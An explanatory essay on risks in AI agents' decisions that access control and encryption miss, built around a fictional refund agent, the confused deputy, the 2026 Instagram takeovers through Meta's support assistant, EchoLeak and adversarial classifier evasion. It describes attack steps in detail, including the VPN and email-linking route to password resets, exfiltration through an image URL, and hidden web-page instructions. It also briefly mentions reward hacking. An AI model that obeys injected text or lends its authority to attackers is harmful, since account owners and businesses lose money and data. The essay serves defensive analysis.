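# Security risks in the decisions AI systems make, and what encryption, access control and compliance do not cover

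## What conventional security protects, and what an AI decision is

Information security protects information, and the computers that hold it, from people who would read, change or destroy it without permission. Its three goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised restrictions on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Encryption, passwords, permissions and audits each serve one or more of these goals.

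AI systems add a kind of harm that comes from their decisions and can occur while these protections work as designed. Many of the newer systems are agents, which choose and carry out actions through software tools. An agent can pay the wrong person or close the wrong account even when the files are encrypted, the logins are genuine and the last audit found no problems.

In a fictional example, an online shop runs a refund agent built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up order records, consults a policy document written by staff, and grants or refuses each refund. It makes 10,000 decisions a day and may pay up to £200 on each without approval. Larger refunds go to a member of staff. The agent could therefore pay out at most £2 million a day without approval (10,000 × £200), though the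 total would usually be a small fraction of that. The shop's security team is competent and has put all the usual controls in place.

### What each control guarantees

Encryption keeps data secret by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Nobody between the customer and the shop can read an encrypted message, and a thief who copies the shop's encrypted disks cannot read them either. To show that a message also arrived unchanged, engineers add a digital signature or a checksum computed with a secret key. The *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the property these checks establish data integrity, and defines it as the absence of unauthorised alteration since the data was created, transmitted or stored.

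The starting point in that definition matters because data can be false when it is created. If a customer writes that a parcel never came when it did, every later check will confirm that the false sentence arrived intact. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer write that encrypting corrupted data "just locks in errors" (*Entries Tagged "integrity"*, Schneier on Security).

Authentication concerns identity. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that belongs to a particular account. The shop therefore learns only that whoever sent the message holds the customer's password, and infers that the sender is the customer. The glossary also defines "authentication intent", but this covers only the user's confirmation that he means to log in, for instance by pressing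 a button, and not what he types afterwards.

Access control decides what an identified party may do. At its simplest it is a rule with three inputs, who is asking, what action they want and which object they want it on, and one output:

allow(who, action, object) = yes or no

For the shop, allow(refund agent, pay refund, order 5521) returns yes whenever the order exists and the sum is £200 or less. Real systems add conditions. "Zero trust" is among the strictest designs. It assumes a breach has probably already happened and grants each party only the access it needs. A Biden executive order, reproduced in a note in the U.S. Code, lists the questions behind each zero-trust access decision as who, what, when, where and how. The list omits why, so the rule can establish that the refund agent may refund order 5521 at three in the afternoon from the shop's own server, but it has no input for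 the reason.

In a compliance audit, an auditor checks that an organisation has the controls that a law or standard requires and, in more thorough audits, that those controls worked over a period. At the shop, the auditor would confirm that records are encrypted, that somebody reviews the list of credentials, and that the £200 limit holds when a tester tries £201. A security audit would not normally cover whether the shop owed the customer the money on order 5521.

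Each of the four controls gives a real guarantee, and the shop should use them all. But all four guarantees could hold even when the shop pays a refund it should have refused.

### What counts as a decision, and what goes into it

For security purposes, a decision is an output of an AI system that causes or permits an action, such as a payment, an approval or a change to an account. Refusing a refund also counts, because it closes the claim, but a summary that nobody acts on does not. The system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The refund agent's principal is the shop, even though most of what the agent reads comes from customers.

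With an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line of code that produced a given payment. A decision by a language model has more parents than that. One can write it as

d = M(training, instructions, message, documents, memory, tool results)

where M is the model and d the decision. Training fixes the model's internal numbers, months before the shop buys access to it, out of text that strangers mostly wrote. The instructions are the standing orders that the shop's developers put in front of every conversation. The message is the customer's. Documents are what the system retrieves for the case at hand, here the refund policy. Memory holds notes from earlier conversations, and tool results are what other programs send back, such as the order record or a courier's tracking page. The model takes in everything after training as one run of text.

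None of the access rule's three inputs (who, action and object) is on the list above. Someone who can change the customer message, the policy document or the tracking page can change d without changing any of those three inputs.

The decision also varies when nobody changes anything, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. CIMemories, a benchmark whose abstract Schneier on Security reprinted in August 2026, gave models user profiles with more than 100 personal attributes each, set them tasks for which some attributes were relevant and others plainly private, and counted how often they disclosed the private ones. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks went from 1 to 40. Running the same prompt five times raised them to 25.1%, with different attributes leaking on different runs. The profiles are synthetic, and newer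 models may do better. Still, each leak was a choice by a system that was authorized to read the memory, so encrypting that memory would not have prevented it.

RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide for organisations that run high-risk AI systems, also lists six places where these systems fail: data inputs and retrieval, tools, the "glue code" that connects steps, identity and access, hosting, and the handling of outputs. Conventional controls are best suited to identity and hosting. RAND says most real-world failures occur in the glue code, which also includes the agent's memory, but it gives no count to support this.

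### Decision integrity

Decision integrity means that a decision's principal would endorse it on true information and that no unauthorised party determined it. Both conditions are necessary. If the policy document is out of date, an agent may grant a refund under a rule the shop dropped last month. Nobody interfered, but the shop would not endorse the payment. In another case, the shop owes a customer £40 and, to be safe, he adds a line to his message that the agent follows as an order to pay. The shop would endorse this refund if it checked, but the customer determined the decision, and the same line would work for someone who is owed nothing.

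The word "determined" needs some care, since every customer message is supposed to influence the outcome. A customer who sends a photograph of a broken vase is giving evidence, which the shop wants its agent to weigh. A customer who gets the agent to stop weighing evidence has taken over the choice. There will be cases in between, flattery and made-up urgency for example, where reasonable people would draw the line differently. (A plain lie about the vase fails on the first half of the definition, because on true information the shop would have said no. Human clerks fall for such lies too.)

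Data integrity is much narrower than decision integrity. *The Age of Integrity*, on Schneier on Security, separates a narrow sense of data integrity, in which nobody has tampered with the data in transit or storage, from a broad sense, in which the data are correct from collection through every later use. The broad sense also covers honest mistakes. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which a control-room process failed to refresh properly, 55 million people lost power, and the damage came to more than $6 billion. They call this a failure of processing integrity. Decision integrity can also fail without an attacker, but it concerns the choice rather than the data. An agent can have an accurate order record and a current policy and still misapply the policy to the order. One can check a file by comparing its checksum with a stored value, but a decision has no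 such value, so somebody has to work out what the shop would have wanted.

Accuracy is different again, because it is an average. Suppose the refund agent gets 99.5% of its decisions right and 50 a day wrong. If the errors involve small orders, some in the customer's favour and some in the shop's, the shop may hardly notice. If fraudsters have instead found a wording that produces errors on demand, and claim £200 each time, the same 50 errors cost the shop £10,000 a day. Accuracy is 99.5% in both cases. Developers measure it on a sample of typical cases, but an attacker chooses a case that produces a profitable error and keeps repeating it.

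### Four stages at which a decision can go wrong

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, offer a way to sort the places where all this can happen. They borrow a loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act, and repeat. An agent runs through the same loop, often several times for one request.

In the observe stage, the refund agent reads the customer's message, the order record and the tracking page. The risks include prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. Raghavan and Schneier note that this stage lacks authentication. The shop's login authenticates the customer as the sender but not the individual sentences in the message, and nothing inside the model marks one stretch of text as having more authority than another.

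Orientation is the stage where the agent interprets what it has observed, using what it learned in training and whatever is in its context. An attacker can corrupt this stage long before the shop has bought anything, through data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from, so that its later decisions change). The third stage is the choice. The paper lists tampering with the fine-tuning that adapts a model to a job, and also two faults that need no outsider, which are reward hacking, where a system learns to score well without doing what its makers wanted, and objectives that never matched the principal's. An agent tuned on customer satisfaction scores might learn to pay whenever a customer asks. At the last stage the agent calls the payment tool, and it may call the wrong tool, rely on a misleading description of what a tool does, or receive an altered output. The payment tool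 doesn't check whether the three earlier stages went well, and pays when an authorised caller sends it an order number and a sum.

Because the stages form a loop, an error in one stage can spread to the others. If the agent mistakenly writes "this customer is pre-approved" into its memory on Monday, that note will be one of its observations on Tuesday.

Raghavan and Schneier conclude from this that an agent can interpret its inputs accurately, produce the matching output, and still be "fully corrupt". They add that a system can have only two of the three qualities fast, smart and secure, because checking every input takes time and today's AI cannot be left to do the checking. At 10,000 decisions a day, the refund agent has under nine seconds for each if it handles them one at a time, so the shop has evidently chosen fast and smart. They give no measurements, and the three-way trade-off is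 best read as a rule of thumb. Their argument also assumes that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's copy of *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* objected that people are unreliable, yet we rely on shops, hospitals and governments, which consist of people. The objection is a good one, and computer security has had a theory of how such institutions stay reliable with unreliable people for nearly forty years.

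### Clark and Wilson's model

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney compared military and commercial security policy. Military systems of the time were chiefly meant to keep secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that the concern in business is instead fraud and error in the books, which requires different mechanisms. The IEEE Computer Society, the National Computer Security Center and others responded by sponsoring a three-day meeting that October, documented in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

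The first of their model's two main ideas, both taken from bookkeeping, is the well-formed transaction. A clerk may change the ledger only by running approved procedures, and each procedure must take the books from one valid state to another, as double-entry accounting does by matching every debit with a credit. Instead of simply giving a user permission to write to a file, the system stores triples of a user, a procedure, and the data on which that user may run that procedure. Someone must first certify that the procedure is correct. Procedures that take input from outside, which Clark and Wilson call unconstrained data, must meet a stricter requirement. They must either turn any input they receive into valid data or reject it.

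The other idea is separation of duty. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third approves payment of the invoice, so a false payment requires collusion. As the reader objected, this makes the whole system more reliable than its members, none of whom has to be especially honest.

Part of this applies directly to the refund agent. The shop can write a payment procedure that rejects any refund larger than the price of the order, or any second refund on the same item, and can test it thoroughly. This protects the ledger, but a well-formed refund can still go to someone who kept the goods. Preventing that depends on the step before payment, where the agent reads a message and concludes that the customer is owed money. That step is also a procedure on unconstrained data, but it can't be certified, because nobody knows how to show that a language model will respond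 properly to every possible text.

Separation of duty is harder to apply to AI agents than it looks. The shop could have a second agent approve what the first proposes, but if both run on the same model and read the same message, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. The arrangement would then protect the shop about as well as two clerks in collusion. Different models would help to the extent that they fail on different inputs, although Raghavan and Schneier count a second model as a second thing to attack. A human approver is a more independent check, but reviewing 10,000 cases a day at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, or some 42 full-time staff. The shop therefore leaves refunds up to £200 to the agent alone and requires human approval above that limit, so that every larger refund involves two parties, as Clark and Wilson would want.

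## How a permitted action can be a security failure

The argument that a refund can pass every control and still be a security failure has three premises:

1. Access control checks whether an identity may perform an action on an object.
2. Whether the action ought to happen now depends on facts that are not among the inputs to that check.
3. An AI system settles those facts from data that other people can influence.

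It follows that somebody who influences the data can get the system to perform an allowed action for his own benefit.

The same thing can be put in symbols. Let F stand for the true facts of a case and D for the data the agent has about them. The shop wants to pay only when F justifies a refund. In practice it pays when

allow(agent, pay refund, order) = yes and M(D) = pay

where M is the model. F does not appear in that line. A customer who has his parcel at home cannot change F, but he wrote part of D, and he only has to find some D for which M(D) = pay.

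The premise about access control is close to a definition. The claim that the deciding facts lie outside the check is easier to dispute, because a programmer can often add a fact to the check. The shop's rule already does this by looking up whether the order exists, and much of the dispute below is about how far this can go. Systems also differ in how much of their data outsiders can influence. Strangers have little influence over an agent that pays staff expenses from a table only the finance department can edit, while a support agent reads what strangers write all day. The argument establishes only that harm is possible, not how often it occurs.

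Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that chatbots can be persuaded and tricked in the same way as human support staff, whom fraudsters have long talked into handing over accounts. The main difference is that a trick that works once is more likely to keep working on an AI agent. A story that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but the same model makes all 10,000 of the shop's decisions each day.

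### Why encryption does not help here

A similar argument holds for encryption. The shop's software must decrypt the customer's message so the refund agent's model can read it. Encryption can protect the message until then, but it doesn't check whether what the customer wrote is true.

Some vendors also offer "confidential computing", which protects data in use by keeping a program's memory encrypted inside an isolated area of the hardware called an enclave. The hardware can produce a cryptographic proof of which code is running there. Rogge argues in *Confidentiality is not security* that even a perfectly protected enclave would carry out an instruction to wire money to an attacker. Rogge runs a company that sells authorisation software, and his advice to spend on authorisation before encryption suits his business, but his point about enclaves is correct. It also holds for homomorphic encryption,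 a technique for calculating on data without decrypting it. The calculation is designed to give the same result as it would on plain text, so a lie that gets someone a refund in plain text would still get them one when the data is encrypted.

### Hardy's confused deputy

Security engineers knew of permitted actions that serve the wrong person long before language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (He called the story "nearly true", having changed inessential details.)

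Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers also gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics there on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

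Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write in any directory except the user's own, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write user output in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, so somebody would have to keep a list of them and update it whenever a new one arrived. Each exception in the operating system's rules either created a security hole in some program or broke another. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

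He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. A user who wants debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it just by supplying its name.

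The refund agent is also a deputy, because the shop gives it authority to pay and it takes requests from customers who have no such authority. Capabilities would help with part of the problem. If the customer's login gave the agent a capability for only that customer's orders, nobody could persuade it to refund a stranger's order. But Hardy's solution depends on a programmer deciding in advance which capability each step uses. The line of code that writes statistics, for example, always uses the statistics capability. A language model chooses its next step while it runs, based partly on what the customer writes.

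### The NCSC on "inherently confusable" deputies

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post on this difference by David C, one of its technical directors. SQL injection is a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers stop it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database engine can never run the text. In David C's experience, many security professionals assume that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way.

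According to David C, a language model cannot be repaired the way a classical confused deputy can, because it takes in commands and data as one run of text. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to prioritise its instructions. Both make attacks harder, but neither creates an enforced boundary between the two. Because the model is "inherently confusable", an organisation can only reduce how often someone confuses it and how much damage follows.

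David C bases this argument on how the models work and offers it as an opinion, without measurements. It could be true even if models resist nearly every attempt. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If a defence stops 99 in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

The post therefore mainly recommends limits outside the model. It advises designers to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party.

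Under this rule, the refund agent would lose the power to pay refunds once it had read a customer's message, because a customer may view his own orders and ask for a refund but may not grant one. The agent could only pass a recommendation to someone else, and if that person simply accepted it, the customer's text would again determine the outcome. The rule gives good security here by removing the automation the shop wanted. David C seems willing to accept such results, and writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

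### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

Meta, the owner of Instagram, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that in March 2026 Meta said it was extending the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords. The assistant was needed because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article, reports Meta's claim that 30% more users in the United States and Canada had recovered hacked accounts the year before because of its automated agents. In its March announcement, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta also claimed that the system could prevent takeovers by detecting a login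 from a new location followed by a new password and profile changes.

At the end of May, hackers circulated a video on Telegram that showed how to take over an account with the assistant's help. The attacker first used a VPN to make his internet connection appear to come from near the victim's home town. He requested a password reset for the victim's account, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link his own email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address. He typed the code into the chat, received a button for resetting the password, and chose a new one. He didn't need malware or access to the victim's mailbox.

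The code proved only that the attacker controlled a mailbox. Authentication, as NIST defines it, requires an authenticator that belongs to the account, and this mailbox belonged to the attacker. The location check did not authenticate the account's owner either. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta's system treated physical location as a sign that a request was authorised, which is why the attackers used a VPN. Where Meta also ran an automated identity check, attackers reportedly passed it with selfie videos generated from the victim's public photographs, a detail The Decoder attributes to The CyberSec Guru, a security blog.

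The compromised accounts included an Obama-era White House account dormant since 2017 and those of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the beauty retailer Sephora. Some intruders posted pro-Iranian messages. Others targeted short user names, which can be resold. The hackers who released the video put the resale value of the stolen names at more than half a million dollars.

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the Attorney General of Nebraska dated 5 June, Meta reported that on 31 May it had discovered a vulnerability in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted recovery system. Meta wrote that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in "a separate code path" the system did not check whether the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account. It therefore sent the reset link to a stranger's address when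 it should have rejected the request.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it, and report that it affected 20,225 people, 30 of whom lived in Maine. Abuse may have started earlier. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

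Meta counted 37 users in Nebraska whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. It called this an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners. The national total presumably uses the same definition. Isaac and Tan, who saw internal Meta documents, give larger numbers for the whole episode: roughly 34,000 accounts affected, of which attackers breached 20,000 and changed the user names of more than 3,500.

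Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, stopped the attack. Quartz reported that the flaw let attackers bypass it. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts without it, and Krebs on Security reports that the hackers said their method failed on protected accounts. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them. That would explain much of the disagreement, since an owner whose password had changed without his knowledge could think his second factor had failed. The evidence favours Meta's version, but the 20,225 figure is not evidence for it if Meta excluded protected accounts from its count.

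It is also unclear how much Meta switched off. In its letter, Meta says it disabled the tool on the day of discovery, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected accounts pass a security check, and that it would repair the email check before relaunching. Isaac and Tan quote internal documents that describe an agreement to leave all products running and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. Both accounts could be true if that experiment was the vulnerable tool. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that hijackings continued for a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

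Most journalists who covered the case wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot, while a Meta spokesman told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and the AI agent was not the cause. Meta has an interest in saying so, since it was introducing a customer-service agent for businesses in the same weeks. Even if Meta is right, the assistant used its authority to have a reset link sent for a person who had no right to one for that account. The same thing happened with Tymshare's billing file, and The CyberSec Guru, according to The Decoder, called the Meta case a textbook confused deputy. The attack did not require a cleverly written message. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought it hardly counted as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a system that could hand over an account in one step.

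Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, expected Meta to block this tactic, but wrote that there are many others which "cannot be blocked as a class", and concluded that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. One of his readers answered that the program that sends reset emails should send them only to an address already on file, and that the AI should have no access to reset codes. For this attack, the reader's argument is stronger, because with those two changes nothing an attacker typed could alter the address, so the choice of tactic would hardly matter.

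### The case for least privilege

A reader could object that the Meta case may show little about AI. On this view, Meta left out an ordinary authorisation check, a mistake web developers have been making and fixing for decades, and the remedy is the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its task requires.

The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with a fictional medical assistant, built on a small language model from 2024, that had a tool for fetching a patient's history by number. Logged in as patient 1, the researchers asked for another patient's records and got them. They then added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that it could access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when they uploaded a web page with a hidden instruction, the assistant disclosed patient 2's records again.

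Finally, Quarkslab changed the tool so that it compared the requested patient number with the logged-in patient's number and refused if they differed. They then restored the original, weaker instructions and repeated the hidden-instruction attack, and the tool denied access. They also give a shorter version in which the model can't supply a patient number at all, because the tool takes it from the login session. Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". This is a serious challenge to the NCSC's position, because the model was as easy to confuse as before, but confusing it no longer gave the attacker anything.

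Survey evidence also supports this. IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches (2026) covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. The most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces connected to the AI (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, and that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. A year earlier, IBM (2025) found AI-related breaches at 13% of organisations, 97% of which lacked such controls.

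The 92% should be compared with the whole sample, in which 60% did not report using these controls either. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the exact share of organisations with an AI-related incident as 21%, or about 126. If 8% of those had proper controls, that is about 10, out of about 241 organisations with controls in the full sample. So roughly 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI incident (10 of 241), compared with 32% of those without (116 of 361). On the face of it, this large difference supports the objection.

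The true difference is probably smaller. The two percentages may come from differently worded questions, and an organisation that has just had an AI breach is more likely to judge that its controls were not "proper". The Ponemon Institute did the research, but IBM, which sells identity and security products, sponsored and analysed it. Emerging Europe points out that the sample is not statistical and that the organisations reported their own failings. It also notes that "AI access controls" in the report include role-based permissions and multifactor authentication, which are good basic measures but do not affect whether a decision was sound.

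A more basic limit is that the survey covers only data breaches. When the refund agent pays a customer who lied about his parcel, nobody has seen a record they shouldn't have, so the shop has no breach to report. IBM's figures would omit such losses however common they were. The survey is therefore decent evidence that missing permissions contribute to many AI breaches, but it doesn't measure how much harm would remain once the permissions were right.

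### A false story from a genuine customer

Suppose the shop takes all of this advice. The refund tool gets the customer's identity from the login session, works only on that customer's orders, pays only to the original card, and refuses refunds over £200. A customer logs in with his own password and second factor. He writes that the £80 headphones he ordered never came, although he has received them. The agent accepts his claim and refunds the £80 to his card.

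Every check in that tool passed correctly. The customer is who he claims to be, the order is his, and customers whose parcels go missing are entitled to a refund. But the shop also needed to know whether the parcel reached him. A permission rule can use a fact like this only if the shop has a record of it that the customer can't alter, and whether the shop has such a record depends on the kind of false claim.

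| False claim | What the shop can check it against | Can a fixed rule refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund on another person's order | The account on the order | Yes |
| Refund larger than the price | The order record | Yes |
| Second refund on the same item | The payment ledger | Yes |
| "It never came", after a normal delivery | The courier's record, which doesn't show who picked the parcel up | Only by also refusing people whose parcels a thief took |
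| "It arrived broken", after the customer dropped it | The customer's own photograph | Only by also refusing people whose goods arrived broken |

Writing the rule more carefully would not remove the limit in the last two rows. Two customers with identical histories, orders and tracking records could send the same message, even though a thief took one customer's parcel from the doorstep and the other customer has his indoors. A rule gives the same output for the same inputs, so the shop either pays both or refuses both. If the shop gets 100 such claims a day at £80 each and 10 are false, paying them all loses £800 a day to fraud. Refusing them all prevents that loss but withholds £7,200 a day from 90 honest customers. The principle of least privilege does not determine which to choose. It can cap the loss, for instance by lowering the limit from £200 to £50, but then the £80 claims go to staff,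 who have the same tracking record to look at.

A defender of least privilege could argue that the shop should collect better facts, for example by requiring a signature on delivery, or by paying for a broken vase only after the customer returns the pieces. These are good measures, because each gives the shop a record of something it would otherwise have to take the customer's word for. But they cost money and annoy honest customers, so no shop applies them to every order. A signature also doesn't show whether the box was empty.

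He can also say that this is ordinary fraud, which shops faced long before computers, and that calling it a security failure stretches the term. He is mostly right about a single lie that would also have fooled a careful clerk, and the shop can treat that loss as a cost of trading. His objection is weaker when a particular wording gets the agent to accept claims a clerk would have questioned. Customers can find such a wording by trial and error and share it, as the Instagram attackers shared their video, and each would be a genuine customer asking about his own order.

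Account recovery has the same difficulty. Once Meta repairs the email check, neither a stranger nor a user who has lost both his password and his old email address can have a reset link sent to a new mailbox. To help that user, Meta would have to judge whether the account is his from other evidence, such as his location, his face or his explanation of what happened. The attackers had already faked the location and, reportedly, the face. If Meta doesn't help him, he stays locked out, which is the problem it built the assistant to solve.

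## How outsiders change a decision without breaking in

The Instagram attackers and the customer who lied about his headphones got the decisions they wanted by supplying information that an AI system took into account. The attackers stole no passwords, and the customer logged in with his own. Outsiders can influence a decision while the system is making it, weeks earlier by changing the system's memory, or months earlier by changing its training data.

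Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. In the NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) propose a common vocabulary for the field. They separate attacks on training from attacks on a finished model, and describe attackers by what they control and what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but can usually send it inputs and see the outputs. When an attacker gets a system to produce the output he wants, Vassilev and colleagues call it an integrity violation, which is one way decision integrity can fail.

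The main attacks differ in when they enter, in what the attacker has to control, and in which conventional check they pass.

| Attack | When it enters | What the attacker must control | A check it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Some of the training data | The dataset's checksum matches |
| Backdoor planted by the trainer | Training | The training process | The supplier's signature on the model file is valid |
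| Memory manipulation | An earlier conversation | A link or document that the user opens | The user's login is genuine |
| Prompt injection | The decision | Some text the model reads | The system has permission to read the text and use its tools |
| Adversarial input | The decision | The input to a classifier | The sender may submit it, and the format is correct |
| False statement | The decision | A record or document the system relies on | The record arrived unaltered from an account that may write it |

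### Prompt injection

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the AI system, while indirect prompt injection comes from somebody else, who plants text where the system will read it, such as on a web page, in a shared document or in an email. The indirect attacker never has to use the system, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim is often the user.

The attack works because developers train language models to carry out requests written in ordinary language, and a model recognises a request largely by its wording. Suppose the refund agent reads a courier's tracking page with a free-text field for delivery notes. The agent's software copies the page into the model's input, after the shop's instructions and the customer's message. If somebody has written a request in the notes, the model may carry it out as though it came from the shop. Training the model to prioritise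 the shop's instructions makes this less likely but, as David C of the NCSC pointed out, not impossible.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. The attack is now known as EchoLeak, and a paper of the same name (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs it from Aim's published account.

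The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business and has no attachment. Nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question about company matters and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows instructions in the email and puts sensitive details from the employee's files into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically, without a click, and this sends the address and the details in it to the attacker's server.

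Microsoft had defences against each of these steps. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, but the attacker had worded his instructions as if for the human recipient, and the classifier let them through. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the attacker could route the image request through Microsoft's servers.

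Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" describes the product that was attacked, and only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. The case is good evidence that one email could get past several layers of defence in a widely used system, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

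Copilot's answer was a decision in the sense used here, because displaying it caused a transfer of data. Encryption and authentication did not affect that decision. The attacker never logged in, the employee logged in properly, and Copilot read only files that the employee was allowed to read. The last step, however, relied on a conventional web security flaw. If Microsoft had kept the Teams service off the list of approved domains, Copilot would still have put the details in its answer, but the image would not have loaded and the data would not have left automatically.

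The refund agent is harder to protect in this way. Its harmful output would be a payment, and the shop can't block payments without giving up the agent's main function. The shop can only limit them, for instance by allowing refunds only for the customer's own orders and only to the original card.

An injection can do harm without stealing or spending anything. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks by researchers that made AI systems summarise sources wrongly, hide certain sources from the user, or recommend fraudulent products. Other attacks made a system useless by giving it a long task to finish before it could answer. An injected email could instruct an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, and so spread like a computer worm.

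### Small changes that flip a classifier

Many automated decisions come from classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as fraud and not fraud, or malware and safe software. An evasion attack alters an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. If f is the classifier, x the original input and t the category the attacker wants, he looks for a change δ that solves

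minimise size(δ) subject to f(x + δ) = t

The size of a change to an input can mean mathematical distance, the number of features changed, or the cost to the attacker. Fraudsters and malware authors must also ensure that the altered input still does its job. For example, malware altered to get past a classifier must still run.

Suppose the shop puts a simple fraud classifier in front of the refund agent. It gives each claim a score:

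score = 0.5 × refunds this year + 0.02 × value in pounds − 0.1 × age of account in months

The classifier sends any claim that scores above 3 to a member of staff. A customer with six refunds this year and a ten-month-old account falsely claims that his £80 headphones never came. He scores 3 for the refunds, plus 1.6 for the price, minus 1 for the age of his account, which makes 3.6. He can't undo his earlier refunds, but if he lies about a £50 item instead, or waits six months, his score falls to exactly 3 and his still-false claim goes through.

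With only three features, he has to make a noticeable change to at least one of them. Many classifiers have thousands, and then tiny changes can add up. If an attacker shifts each of n features by an amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where the w's are the weights. To lower a score by 0.6 when there are 10 features with a weight of 0.5 each, he must shift every feature by 0.12. With 10,000 such features, a shift of 0.00012 is enough. This helps explain why researchers can alter a photograph so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person sees no difference.

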